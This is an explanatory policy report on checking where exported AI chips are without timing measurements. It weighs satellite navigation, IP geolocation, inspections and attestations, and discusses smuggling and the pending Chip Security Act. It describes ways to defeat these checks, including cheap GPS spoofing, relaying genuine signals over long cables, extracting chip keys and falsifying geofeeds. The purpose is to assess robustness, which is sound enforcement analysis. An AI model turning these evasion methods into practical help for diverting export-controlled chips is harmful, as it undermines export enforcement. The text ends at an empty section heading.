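# Locating AI accelerators without latency measurement: satellite navigation, network and radio data, inspections and attestations

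## What must a location check prove about an AI chip?

AI accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors for training and running AI models. Since 2022, US export controls have limited sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and certain other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls. It can license a shipment to a data center in Malaysia, but it has no routine way to check whether the chips are still in Malaysia a year later. BIS wants to catch diversion, which is the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow.

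Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale. The method researchers and legislators discuss most often is timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The alternatives rely on satellite-navigation receivers, internet addresses, cell towers and Wi-Fi, visits by inspectors, or signed statements from a data center or its machines.

### How chips drop out of sight

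In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gave two reasons AI chips are easy to smuggle. First, American companies design most of the chips sold abroad, but factories outside the US make them, so US law enforcement has less chance to notice a diversion or intervene. Second, the designer often does not sell to the final user. A chip may go from a server manufacturer to a distributor to a reseller before it reaches a data center, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

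Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described a common smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country legally imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China, and then the shell company disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, others 10,000.

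BIS looks for smuggling schemes in trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks, in which government officers visit to confirm that the declared user has the exported item. These sources catch smugglers, but none of them routinely shows where a given chip is.

The scale of chip smuggling is uncertain. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, about as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. Much less is documented, though the more than ten schemes exposed by US indictments and press investigations set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models to estimate the total from known cases, but the results depend heavily on how much smuggling has gone undetected. Feldgoise mentioned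 50 percent and 90 percent as possible undetected shares. The true total would be twice the detected amount at 50 percent and ten times at 90 percent. The same evidence is therefore compatible with totals that differ by a factor of five, and the 450,000 figure indicates little more than the order of magnitude.

There is no longer any dispute that some smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China.

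### Identity, place and time

A location check must prove that the chip is the one in question, that it is where it should be, and that it is there now. A method can prove one or two of these claims without proving the rest.

Suppose a Malaysian company has a license for 1,000 chips and has secretly sent all of them to Shenzhen. BIS asks where they are, and the company offers three pieces of genuine evidence. First, it has the chips sign a message. Modern AI chips can hold a chip identity key, a secret key that a chip uses to sign messages and prove which chip it is. If BIS sends a fresh random number and gets it back with a valid signature, it knows that the right chip is responding now, but a signature made in Shenzhen looks the same as one made in Malaysia. Second, the company provides a correct, current reading from a satellite-navigation receiver in its Malaysian server hall, but the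 reading gives the position of the receiver, not the chips. Third, it sends an inspector's report, with serial numbers, from the month the chips arrived. The report establishes which chips the inspector saw and where they were that day, but not where they are now.

Even together, the documents do not prove where the chips are. They cover identity, place and time, but each describes a different object or moment, so they could all be true while 1,000 chips are in Shenzhen. A sound check has to identify the chip and establish its place and the time in a single act. When location methods fail, it is often because they locate an antenna, a network connection or a label, and someone has moved the chip away from it.

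The claim about a chip's location can also be stronger or weaker. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, distinguishes showing that a chip is not in a restricted country from finding out where it is. The first task is much easier and may be enough for catching smugglers. Confirming that a chip is at its declared site falls between the two, and requires a registry that records each chip's serial number or key, its owner and its declared location.

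A registry also helps a verifier notice when a chip stops reporting. An owner who cannot fake a chip's location can still disconnect it from the verifier, and the missing reports are a warning only if somebody knows that the chip exists and should be reporting. IAPS treats chips that stop reporting, or that report from the middle of an ocean, as leads for investigators.

No location check shows who is using the chip. A data center in Malaysia can rent its processors over the internet to a customer in China while every chip stays in its licensed rack. Detecting this kind of diversion to a forbidden user requires other tools.

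### Timing as the yardstick

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, ties the three claims together in a single exchange. A landmark server, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs it with its identity key and sends it back, and the server measures the time. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel at about two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. IAPS gives the resulting limit as

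D = 200 × T,

where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D is the greatest possible distance in kilometers between the chip and the landmark. The server measures the round trip, so it halves the figure first. A round trip of 4 ms means 2 ms each way, and the chip is at most 400 km away.

Congestion, an indirect cable route, a slow processor or an operator who deliberately holds back the answer can make the chip look farther away but never nearer, because each lengthens the delay. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore through fiber. If the signed answer arrives in 4 ms, the chip that signed it is not in Shenzhen.

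A quick answer is thus stronger evidence of location than a slow one. Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York via Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. Even with no other delay, timing would correctly place the sender within 11,050 km of New York, but that rules out very little.

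The limit of 200 km per millisecond also applies only to signals in glass fiber. Radio signals through air or space travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an adversary with its own radio link could beat the fiber limit. A cautious verifier can use the higher speed, at which the 4 ms answer allows 600 km instead of 400. No faster link can defeat that limit, but fewer honest chips may pass the check. In trials with real landmark data, IAPS judged that honest chips might fail to answer fast enough in more than half of cases.

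Whether such circles are small enough depends on geography. A 4 ms round trip to a landmark in Singapore places a chip within 400 km. That rules out all of mainland China, but it cannot distinguish Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, which is about 300 km away. Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad are only about 100 km apart, so a landmark in Gdansk could distinguish them only if the round trip took less than 1 ms.

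### Three families of methods

IAPS sorts technical methods for locating a device into three families. In asset-reported methods, the device works out its own position from outside signals, usually from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as GPS and Galileo, and reports it. Topology-based methods take what the device is connected to or can detect, such as its internet address, nearby Wi-Fi networks or cell towers, and match this with known locations. Delay-based methods estimate the device's location from message travel times.

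| Family | Source of the position | Typical precision | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-reported | The device's own calculation from satellite signals | About 3 to 100 m | A receiver with an unobstructed signal |
| Topology-based | A match between nearby networks or transmitters and a map of them | About 50 to 500 m in most cities, for phones | Usually an antenna |
| Delay-based | Response times measured against landmark servers | About 10 to 1,000 km | Landmark servers; probably nothing on the chip |

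By these IAPS figures, timing methods are by far the least precise. Brass and Aarne still recommend them, because precision describes how small an area a method reports, not whether the chip is actually there. A satellite fix precise to three meters is worthless if the chip's owner has fed the receiver false signals, and researchers have fooled receivers this way with about $200 of equipment.

Inspections and company statements fall outside this scheme. They rest on what a person observes or a company reports, and no physical law limits how wrong they can be. But they can show things that signals cannot, such as whether a server contains the chips listed on its label.

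### Who is trying to cheat?

Whether a method is good enough depends on the adversary. IAPS adopts three classes of adversary from earlier work by Aarne, Fist and Withers on governing AI chips.

A minimally adversarial owner, such as an ordinary US technology company, spends little on cheating and very much wants to avoid discovery. An easily fooled method may be enough for such an owner, because the threat of punishment provides most of the deterrence.

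A covertly adversarial owner will spend a lot of money to defeat the check but does not want anyone to find out. IAPS includes international shell companies and companies with suspicious ties to adversarial governments in this class. Export enforcement mostly faces owners of this kind, and checking their chips requires exceptionally secure software or hardware.

An openly adversarial owner, such as a rogue state or its intelligence service, commits very large resources and does not care about being caught. Only provably secure mechanisms would work against such an owner.

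The shell companies in Grunewald's account do not fit neatly into this scheme. A firm that plans to vanish once the chips have left has little to fear from an inspector who arrives six months later. It may have a small trader's budget but, after the first few weeks, care as little about being discovered as a hostile state does. The speed of detection matters as much as its certainty for such a firm, which is why the third claim includes the word "now".

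### Four criteria for comparison

Spoofability is how easily an adversary can make a method report a false location. It depends on how much money and skill a successful deception requires, and how likely it is to be discovered. An adversary can spoof a location without forging data. In a relay, the adversary picks up genuine signals in one place and passes them to a device in another, which then appears to be where the signals were picked up.

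Hardware cost covers any receiver or antenna added to the chip, any equipment added to the server or building, and any network of landmark servers. Space on a leading AI chip is scarce, and IAPS expects manufacturers to resist giving any of it up. For inspections, the main expenses are labor and travel.

Precision is the size of the area to which a method can narrow down the chip's location. Greater precision is not always worthwhile, since country-level precision is enough to enforce most export rules, except near borders. Spotting a large undeclared cluster of chips takes precision of a few kilometers. Very fine precision also reveals information that a legitimate owner may want to protect.

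The last criterion is whether the method works on chips already sold. A method that needs a new component helps only with future products, and if smuggling estimates are roughly right, hundreds of thousands of chips have already been smuggled. Methods that need only a software update, or nothing from the chip at all, could in principle work on chips already in use.

### What the Chip Security Act would accept

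Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment for covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible at the time.

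The bill would accept methods that do not rely on timing, such as periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination and certifications by the company. It would also accept ping-based verification or other mechanisms that Commerce approves. Rehman notes that one of these is enough and that Commerce chooses which.

These options prove different things. An audit can establish a chip's identity and its place on the day of the visit. A ping shows that a particular chip is answering now from within a certain distance. A certification covers all three claims but relies on the company's word. Under the bill's general standard, the only question is whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, which is the narrow form of the place claim, while the audit option refers to a specific approved site.

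The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the mandate, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

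The bill would pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In November, Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two related export-control bills to the defense bill. Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last one needed.

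As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. Congressional leaders were expected to release the text of the defense package within days, and both chambers still have to vote on it. Its wording may differ from the committee's March version. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so it is unclear how much weight the final law will give to each kind of proof.

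## Can a satellite-navigation receiver locate a chip in a data center?

Satellite-navigation receivers are cheap and fix a position to within meters, compared with tens or hundreds of kilometers for timing over the internet. But they measure the position of their antenna, which in a data center is seldom in the same room as the chip.

### Four satellites, four unknowns

Every GNSS satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver notes when the signal arrives, subtracts the time it was sent and multiplies the difference by the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The result is the distance to the satellite only if the receiver's clock is right, which it rarely is. The satellites carry atomic clocks, while an ordinary receiver has a quartz clock that may run fast or slow by one part in a million. After a week without correction, such a clock is wrong by about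 0.6 seconds, which makes the calculated distance wrong by about 180,000 km.

The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more unknown. What it measures for each satellite is a pseudorange, a distance with the clock error mixed in:

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the pseudorange to satellite i, sᵢ is the satellite's position, which the satellite broadcasts, and x is the receiver's position. The term |sᵢ − x| is the true distance between them, c is the speed of light, and b is how far ahead the receiver's clock is. (The full equation also has small corrections for the atmosphere and the satellites' clocks.) The position x has three coordinates, so with b there are four unknowns, and solving for them takes four equations, one from each of four satellites.

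This works because b is the same in every equation. If the clock is one microsecond ahead, every pseudorange is 300 m too long, and solving the equations attributes that shared excess to the clock. The receiver gets both its position and the correct time, which is why telephone networks and power grids use GNSS to set their clocks.

A smartphone under open sky is typically accurate to about 5 m. Buildings, bridges and trees reduce that accuracy, but even a 100 m error, the upper end of the range IAPS gives, is small enough to tell one data center from another.

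However, the satellites only transmit, and they do not detect who receives their signals. All the measuring happens on the premises of the company under suspicion, and the verifier receives the result, whereas in delay-based verification the verifier's own server measures the time.

### Reception among the racks

A GPS signal travels more than 20,000 km and reaches the ground with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. This is weaker than the receiver's own thermal noise, so the receiver can detect the signal only by searching for a known pattern. It can tolerate little further loss, but a reinforced-concrete roof can absorb 99 percent or more of the power, and sheet metal blocks nearly all of it.

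AI accelerators usually sit in metal servers and racks, inside buildings full of electronics that emit radio noise. IAPS thinks chips there are unlikely to receive satellite signals consistently. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also notes that the signals often cannot get through a data center's walls, so a receiver built into the chip would be of little use without an antenna outside.

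The standard solution is an antenna on the roof, with an amplifier and a cable to a receiver indoors. Some data centers already have this equipment for keeping time. Google, for example, installed GPS receivers with their own antennas, along with atomic clocks, so that its Spanner database could put transactions on different continents in the right order. Smaller operators can get the time over the internet and may have no antenna. Where there is an antenna, it usually feeds only a few time servers. To locate chips, the operator would have to distribute the signal to every AI server or use one receiver's location for all the chips in the hall.

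There seem to be no published estimates of what this would cost for AI data centers. Receiver modules sell for tens of dollars and roof antennas for up to a few hundred, while cabling and labor costs depend on the building. Installing one receiver per hall would cost little compared with a single AI server, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Building receivers into the chips is harder to justify because space on them is scarce. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* cites Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon, who calculated in 2020 that embedding location tracking would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Wood attributed the increase to the cost of final programming and testing in secure rooms, with minimum quantities and guaranteed use of capacity, so the figure is not a price for satellite hardware. An extra $3 would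 hardly matter on an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The chip space and the redesign would matter more, and the antenna would still have to go on the roof.

### From the antenna to the chip

If the receiver downstairs reports a position in Malaysia, that is the position of the roof antenna, however long the cable between them. A signal takes about half a microsecond to pass through 100 m of cable, which makes every pseudorange 150 m longer. In the equation, this adds 150 m to the clock term, c·b, and leaves the position, x, unchanged. Engineers who install timing receivers therefore correct the clock for the length of the cable.

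This is convenient for an honest operator, but it also means that nobody can tell from the coordinates how long the cable is or what is at the other end of it.

A verifier then has to connect the receiver with a particular chip, which is known as the binding problem. In the simplest arrangement, the chip uses its identity key to sign the receiver's coordinates together with a random number from the verifier. The signature shows that this chip signed these coordinates just now. It does not show that the coordinates are the chip's own, because the operator's software may have supplied them.

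Ootani (2026), in *Graduated Trust Gating for IoT Location Verification*, likewise argues that a cryptographic proof of a connected device's location is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Ootani tested software that scores the plausibility of each location reading on five signs, including impossible jumps, suspiciously perfect accuracy and disagreement with nearby networks. On a real Android phone, a sudden move from Tokyo to Miami failed at once, but a false position about 550 m from the true one passed all 60 checks at the normal threshold. A stricter threshold referred all 60 to a stronger check, but Ootani assumed that this check would work and did not build the trusted source of location evidence it needs.

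In Ootani's 10,000 simulated traces, 11.4 percent of the false ones still passed the stricter threshold. An attacker who controls the satellite signal, the network and the sensors can get past all five signs, and a data center's operator is well placed to control all three. A chip in a rack also offers less to check than a phone, because it does not move and its genuine record is a single repeated point.

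The receiver could have its own signing key, so that ordinary server software could not change the coordinates. It could also sit closer to the chip. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a design for locating chips by 5G radio, puts the radio and the cryptographic hardware in the same package as the processor, because any other placement leaves a "stretchable link between radio and key". The system measures round-trip time, so a longer link adds delay, but each millisecond of slack in the verifier's time limit lets about 100 km of relay go undetected.

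The same packaging would help less with satellite navigation. It would keep the receiver with the chip, but someone could still lengthen the link between the receiver and its antenna without changing the reported position.

Another option is for chips to check that their neighbors are still nearby. Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of Caspia Technologies, described to Semiconductor Engineering a technology in which neighboring systems keep pinging one another. The pings reveal when a system has been taken away from the rest, but not where the group is. In principle, one satellite receiver could then locate a whole group of chips. This would make it harder to sell off a few chips from a large installation. It would do much less against a shell company that ships all its chips to China together, because the chips would still be near each other.

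All these arrangements also depend on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. A second device in the approved data center could then use that key to sign the data center's coordinates while the chip was elsewhere. They propose identifying processors by measurable differences in their hardware instead, and re-identified up to 100 percent of them in small-scale tests. This would strengthen the proof of identity, but the coordinates would need a separate safeguard.

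### False signals and lost signals

An operator can also deceive the receiver by radio, without altering its software. Civil GPS signals have traditionally carried no encryption or authentication, and their format is public. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting anything. Counterfeiting the signals has been cheap since at least 2018, the date of the $200 demonstration that IAPS cites.

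IAPS applies this to a "region-locked" accelerator, which works only in permitted countries. If the accelerator relies on GPS, a false signal could make it run in a forbidden country, and the regulator would have no way of knowing.

According to *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025), many receivers in use cannot protect themselves even from broadcast spoofing that is easy to detect. Satellites in low orbit can locate the transmitters, and companies such as Spire Global and HawkEye 360 sell this as a service. This is useful for ships and aircraft, which are affected by false signals that spread over large areas. But the satellites could not detect a false signal that never leaves a data hall.

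Interference is also common enough to affect honest operators. The Belfer Center at Harvard reports that Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for more than 1,000 commercial vessels in the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea on one day in March 2026. It adds that China has systems that can make foreign receivers calculate a false location. Poland and its neighbors reported frequent interference around the Baltic Sea throughout 2025.

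A data center in such a region could lose its position for reasons unrelated to its owner. A missing or absurd reading there is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, and a dishonest owner could use those same reasons as an excuse.

### What the remedies protect

Engineers have developed several defenses against false signals, at very different stages of readiness.

| Remedy | What it adds | Status |
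|---|---|---|
| Galileo OSNMA | Proof that the navigation data come from Galileo | In service since July 2025, free to use |
| GPS Chimera | Proof covering the data and the ranging signal | Experimental; a US test satellite for it, NTS-3, launched in August 2025 |
| Encrypted military signals | A ranging signal that outsiders cannot generate | In use, but only by armed forces and other authorized users |
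| Spoofing-resistant receivers | Checks for signs of a false signal | Available in specialized equipment; rare in ordinary receivers |
| Satellite Time and Location (STL) | A stronger, encrypted signal from low orbit | On sale as a subscription service |

With Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), a Galileo satellite adds short cryptographic tags to its navigation data and releases the key later. The receiver stores the data and tags until the key arrives, then checks that they match. A forger cannot make valid tags in time because the key is not yet public. The receiver's clock only needs to be accurate to within tens of seconds to confirm that the tags arrived before the key was released.

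OSNMA authenticates the content of the message, including the satellite's orbit and clock data, so in the range equation it protects sᵢ. No tag in the message can authenticate the pseudorange ρᵢ, because the receiver obtains it by measuring when the signal arrives.

Chimera, a proposal from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, goes further by hiding marks in the ranging code, the rapid pattern of pulses that a receiver uses to measure arrival times. It reveals later where the marks were. A forger who generated the pattern without knowing the marks would get them wrong.

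Military signals achieve something similar by encrypting the whole ranging code. A review of receiver testing by the US Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, DSIAC (2025), covers the older P(Y) code, the newer M-code, and antennas that adjust the directions from which they receive. To use these signals for export enforcement, the United States would have to install military equipment in commercial data centers abroad, leaving the equipment and its keys in the hands of companies it does not fully trust. Encryption also does not prevent jamming. The Belfer Center cites documents that describe GPS disruption as damaging to the performance of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, and of the kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones.

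Spoofing-resistant receivers check for physical signs of deception, such as signals that all arrive from one direction, since genuine signals come from satellites all over the sky. IAPS wrote in 2024 that such receivers had not been widely adopted and that the extra antennas or gyroscopes they typically need would probably not fit on an AI chip. A server or a roof has more room. But these receivers are made for a captain or pilot who wants to know the true position and won't tamper with the equipment. Under export controls, the person with access to the antenna socket may be the one trying to deceive the receiver.

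STL is the only one of the five that addresses indoor reception. It uses Iridium communications satellites, which orbit at about 780 km, far below the GPS satellites. Iridium advertises a signal about 1,000 times as strong as GPS's. In 2024 it bought Satelles, which had developed STL. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, name STL and OSNMA as services that may resist spoofing better than GPS. They expect that chip owners or users would probably have to set up antennas and that whoever runs the location scheme would have to pay for access. They also say the chip may need a secure clock nearby to guard against replayed signals.

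### Why a genuine signal can give a false place

The need for that clock follows from the range equation. Consider a chip in Shenzhen whose receiver gets its signals from an antenna in Singapore, 2,600 km away. The signals are genuine, but they reach the receiver late. If the delay is τ for all of them, the receiver measures

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x_A| + c·(b + τ)

where x_A is the position of the antenna. The delay appears in every equation, always added to the clock error. More satellites do not help, because each new equation contains the same sum, b + τ, and none contains τ alone. The solution is a precise position in Singapore and a clock error that is too large by τ.

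Over this distance, τ through fiber is at least 13 ms, which adds 3,900 km to every pseudorange. As with the 100 m cable, the receiver still computes the antenna's position correctly to within a few meters, but it sets its clock by the delayed signals, so the clock is then 13 ms behind.

Authentication does not change this result. Every OSNMA tag is valid because the satellite sent it, and a clock check that allows tens of seconds cannot detect a delay of 13 ms. Chimera's hidden marks would also be in the right places. IAPS notes that even encrypted military signals might be vulnerable to replay, depending on how the system works.

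An independent, trusted clock next to the chip would make it possible to distinguish b from τ. The chip could compare the time in the satellite signal with that clock and reject signals that arrive too late. If the clock can reveal any delay longer than 1 ms, the antenna can be at most 200 km away through fiber, or 300 km by radio, so the relay from Singapore would fail.

The system still finds the antenna to within a few meters, but the chip could be hundreds of kilometers from the antenna, depending on the clock. To place the chip within 3 km of the antenna, the system would need a clock that can detect a delay of 10 microseconds, because a radio link could carry the signal that far in that time.

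Keeping such a clock accurate is difficult. A quartz clock that drifts by one part in a million is wrong by 1 ms after about 17 minutes. A clock stable to one part in ten billion would take about 116 days to drift that far, but that stability requires an atomic clock or something close to it. The clock must also be set from a source other than the satellite signal, because its purpose is to check that signal. A trusted server could send the time over the internet in a signed exchange, and the round-trip time would limit the error. But that exchange is itself a ping, so it would bound the chip's distance from the server without any satellites.

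### The case for satellites near borders

The best argument for satellite navigation is that it could help where timing is too coarse. Among groups that support the Chip Security Act, the CAIS Action Fund says timing can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km), and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles (97 km).

The foundation considers this enough for almost perfect accuracy at the country level, which is plausible for most of the world. Seoul and Qingdao, on China's coast, are about 600 km apart, so even an error twice the median would not confuse them. But Gdansk, in Poland, and Kaliningrad, in Russia, are only about 100 km apart, and half of the errors exceed the median of 97 km. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that satellite methods could be particularly valuable for chips near the border of a country under export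 controls, provided the methods are secure enough and affordable.

The first condition is the hard one to meet, because short distances also make relays fast. Over 100 km, fiber adds only half a millisecond, and a radio link about a third of a millisecond. A clock that easily detects a relay from Singapore to Shenzhen could miss one from Gdansk to Kaliningrad. An ordinary quartz clock would drift enough to hide the radio delay in less than six minutes. Interference is also frequent in the southern Baltic, so honest data centers there would sometimes have no usable reading.

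Recent assessments of chip tracking give satellite navigation little weight. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes six ways to check a chip's location that could be in place within about a year, and none uses satellite navigation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET had judged methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, and GPS was among the methods that fell short on security.

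These judgments are right for smugglers, but satellite readings still have a modest use for companies that want to comply. A cloud company in Gdansk that wants to keep its export license has little reason to build a relay and much to lose if an inspector finds one. A signed reading from its roof antenna is cheap and can settle a question that timing leaves open. If the chips later turn up in Kaliningrad, the false reading is also evidence of deliberate deception. The reading adds almost no protection against a firm that plans to disappear with the chips.

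A receiver may be more useful at the landmark server than at the chip. A landmark near the border needs a known position and a good clock, and satellite navigation can supply both. The verifier would control the antenna, cable and server, so solving the binding problem would not depend on the chip owner's honesty. The verifier would still need to measure timing between the landmark and the chip.

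## What does an IP address reveal about a chip's location?

Every packet a server sends over the internet carries a source address for replies. The recipient can look up this address in a database that maps addresses to places, a technique called IP geolocation. The technique needs no antenna and no cooperation from the chip. IAPS classes it as a topology-based method, along with databases of Wi-Fi access points, but it is much coarser than the other methods in that class. The lookup gives a location for the address, but the chip may be somewhere else.

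### How a geolocation database is built

An IP address is a number, and nothing in it refers to a place. Networks receive addresses in blocks called prefixes. In IPv4, the older and still common kind of IP address, each address has 32 bits, so the prefix 192.0.2.0/24 contains the 2⁸ = 256 addresses that share its first 24 bits. Companies that sell geolocation databases have to infer a location, usually for a whole block at a time. According to *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026), these companies combine registry records, routing data, files from network operators and their own measurements.

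Five regional internet registries allocate blocks of IP addresses and keep public WHOIS records of who holds each one. A record usually includes a country, but this may be the country of the holder's head office. Holders also sell and lease blocks across continents. The leasing company Larus publishes a file that assigns 6,747 prefixes to 114 countries, and *Geoflaw* (Gasser and Beverly, 2026) found that 6,697 of them belong to the African registry's address space. Some databases keep a block's old location for weeks or months after it changes hands, according to participants in an Internet Architecture Board workshop (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026, *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation*).

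Routing data show which network currently carries an address block. Networks constantly announce to one another which blocks they can reach, and anyone can collect these announcements. An announcement narrows the location considerably if the block belongs to a provider that operates only in Malaysia, but adds very little if it belongs to a global cloud company.

Operators can also publish the locations of their addresses in a file called a geofeed. Each line gives a prefix and, optionally, a country, region and city. *RFC 8805* (Kline, Duleba and colleagues, 2020), which defines the format, gives the example of internet-engineering conferences, which take the same addresses from city to city and edit the file each time. Database companies may treat a geofeed "as a hint only", and they are responsible for checking its accuracy.

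Geofeeds now cover about 335 million IPv4 addresses, nearly ten times as many as in October 2023. Gasser and Beverly collected them weekly from August to November 2026 and found more than 5,000 different files. About one in five broke the format rules, and 12 to 20 percent of the links failed each week. Two or more files listed different countries for about 1,200 prefixes. One operator's files listed the same block of 256 addresses in both Sydney and Singapore, and a garbled third entry probably placed it in Hong Kong.

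The rules provide for cryptographic signatures on geofeeds, but Gasser and Beverly found none in use. In *Geofeed Adoption and Authentication*, Desai, Yu and Thottungal Valapu (2025) also judged that the signature scheme lacks key security features. Even a perfect signature would prove only who wrote the file, so an operator could still sign a false location.

Hostnames can also hint at location, because many operators name their routers after cities or airports, and software can decode the names. These hints can be wrong. *Through the Looking Glass* (Leung and Gasser, 2026) describes a router belonging to GTT, a network operator that usually puts an airport code in its router names. The router's name contains "mct", the code for Muscat in Oman, but response times showed that it was in North America.

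Database companies also accept corrections from customers. Dowling, Martins and Donnini write in *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?* that many companies have no clear way to verify these corrections or the geofeeds. All three work for IPinfo, which sells a database built on its own measurements, so they have a commercial interest in making this criticism, but it is consistent with the geofeed studies' findings.

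### Where the databases themselves use timing

Some databases do measure response times. IPinfo pings addresses from more than 1,300 servers in about 170 countries. The time each reply takes sets a maximum distance between that server and the responding machine, so the machine must be within range of every server that got a reply. If a registry record places an address in Somalia but a server in Nice gets a reply from it in 0.3 ms, the record is wrong.

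Timing replies from an IP address relies on the same physics as ping-based verification of a chip. In ping-based verification, a landmark server times a fresh reply from the chip itself. The database company instead times whatever machine answers at the address, which may be a router or a gateway, and no chip signs the reply. The company then stores the result, and a customer may look it up days or weeks later.

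Many machines do not answer pings. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) timed exchanges with 113,655 addresses that were scanning the internet. For 6,852 of them, or 6 percent, the location in IPinfo's database or its competitor MaxMind's was physically impossible. Of these addresses, 41 percent had never answered the researchers' ordinary pings. A data center that blocks incoming pings for security would also be hard to measure, so the database would have to rely on what others had declared.

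### Homes, schools and data centers

Accuracy figures for IP geolocation depend heavily on whose addresses the researchers tested. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries. The true locations came from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices whose hosts report where they are, and from schools with known coordinates. Each database put fewer than 1 percent of the observations in the wrong country.

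The databases were less accurate at locating addresses within countries. Median errors were 3 to 16 km for fixed connections and 179 to 207 km for mobile ones. In Asia, 53 to 61 percent of observations were more than 100 km off, depending on the database. Most of those errors were within the right country, so they would matter little for export controls. But they rule out using the lookup to confirm that a chip is at a particular licensed site.

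Data centers seem to be much harder to locate. Leung and Gasser ran the closest test, using looking-glass servers, which are public machines that internet providers, hosting companies and cloud services run so that outsiders can measure connections from inside their networks. They took each server's advertised location as true unless timing ruled it out, then checked six databases against those locations for about 2,750 IPv4 addresses. Five of the databases had the right country for only 56 to 65 percent of the addresses and the right city for 16 to 30 percent. The sixth, IPinfo's, had the right country for 95.7 percent and the right city for 78.3 percent. For the newer IPv6 addresses, no database had the right country for more than 69 percent.

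Leung and Gasser both work for IPinfo, and they used its timing network to remove servers with false locations. The same measurements therefore influenced both the reference locations and IPinfo's database, which scored best. Marques and Gasser, who also work there, ran a different test with public RIPE Atlas measurements of about a million IPv4 addresses. IPinfo came first again, but by a smaller margin. Response times were consistent with the listed country for 98.7 percent of its entries, compared with 93.6 to 95.8 percent for its three competitors. This test is easier to pass because response times can also be consistent with the wrong country, such as Singapore for an address in Kuala Lumpur. IPinfo is probably more accurate than its competitors, but how much more is uncertain.

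Marques and Gasser also found that the listed coordinates were impossible for 4 to 21 percent of IPv4 router addresses, but for only 1 to 3 percent of the rest. A likely reason is that one company can spread a block of infrastructure addresses over several countries, while a home internet provider tends to use a block in one region.

None of these samples consists of AI clusters, and the looking-glass sample includes few servers in China. Still, the error rate of under 1 percent comes from homes and schools, so a regulator should not assume it holds for data centers.

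### The address and the machine behind it

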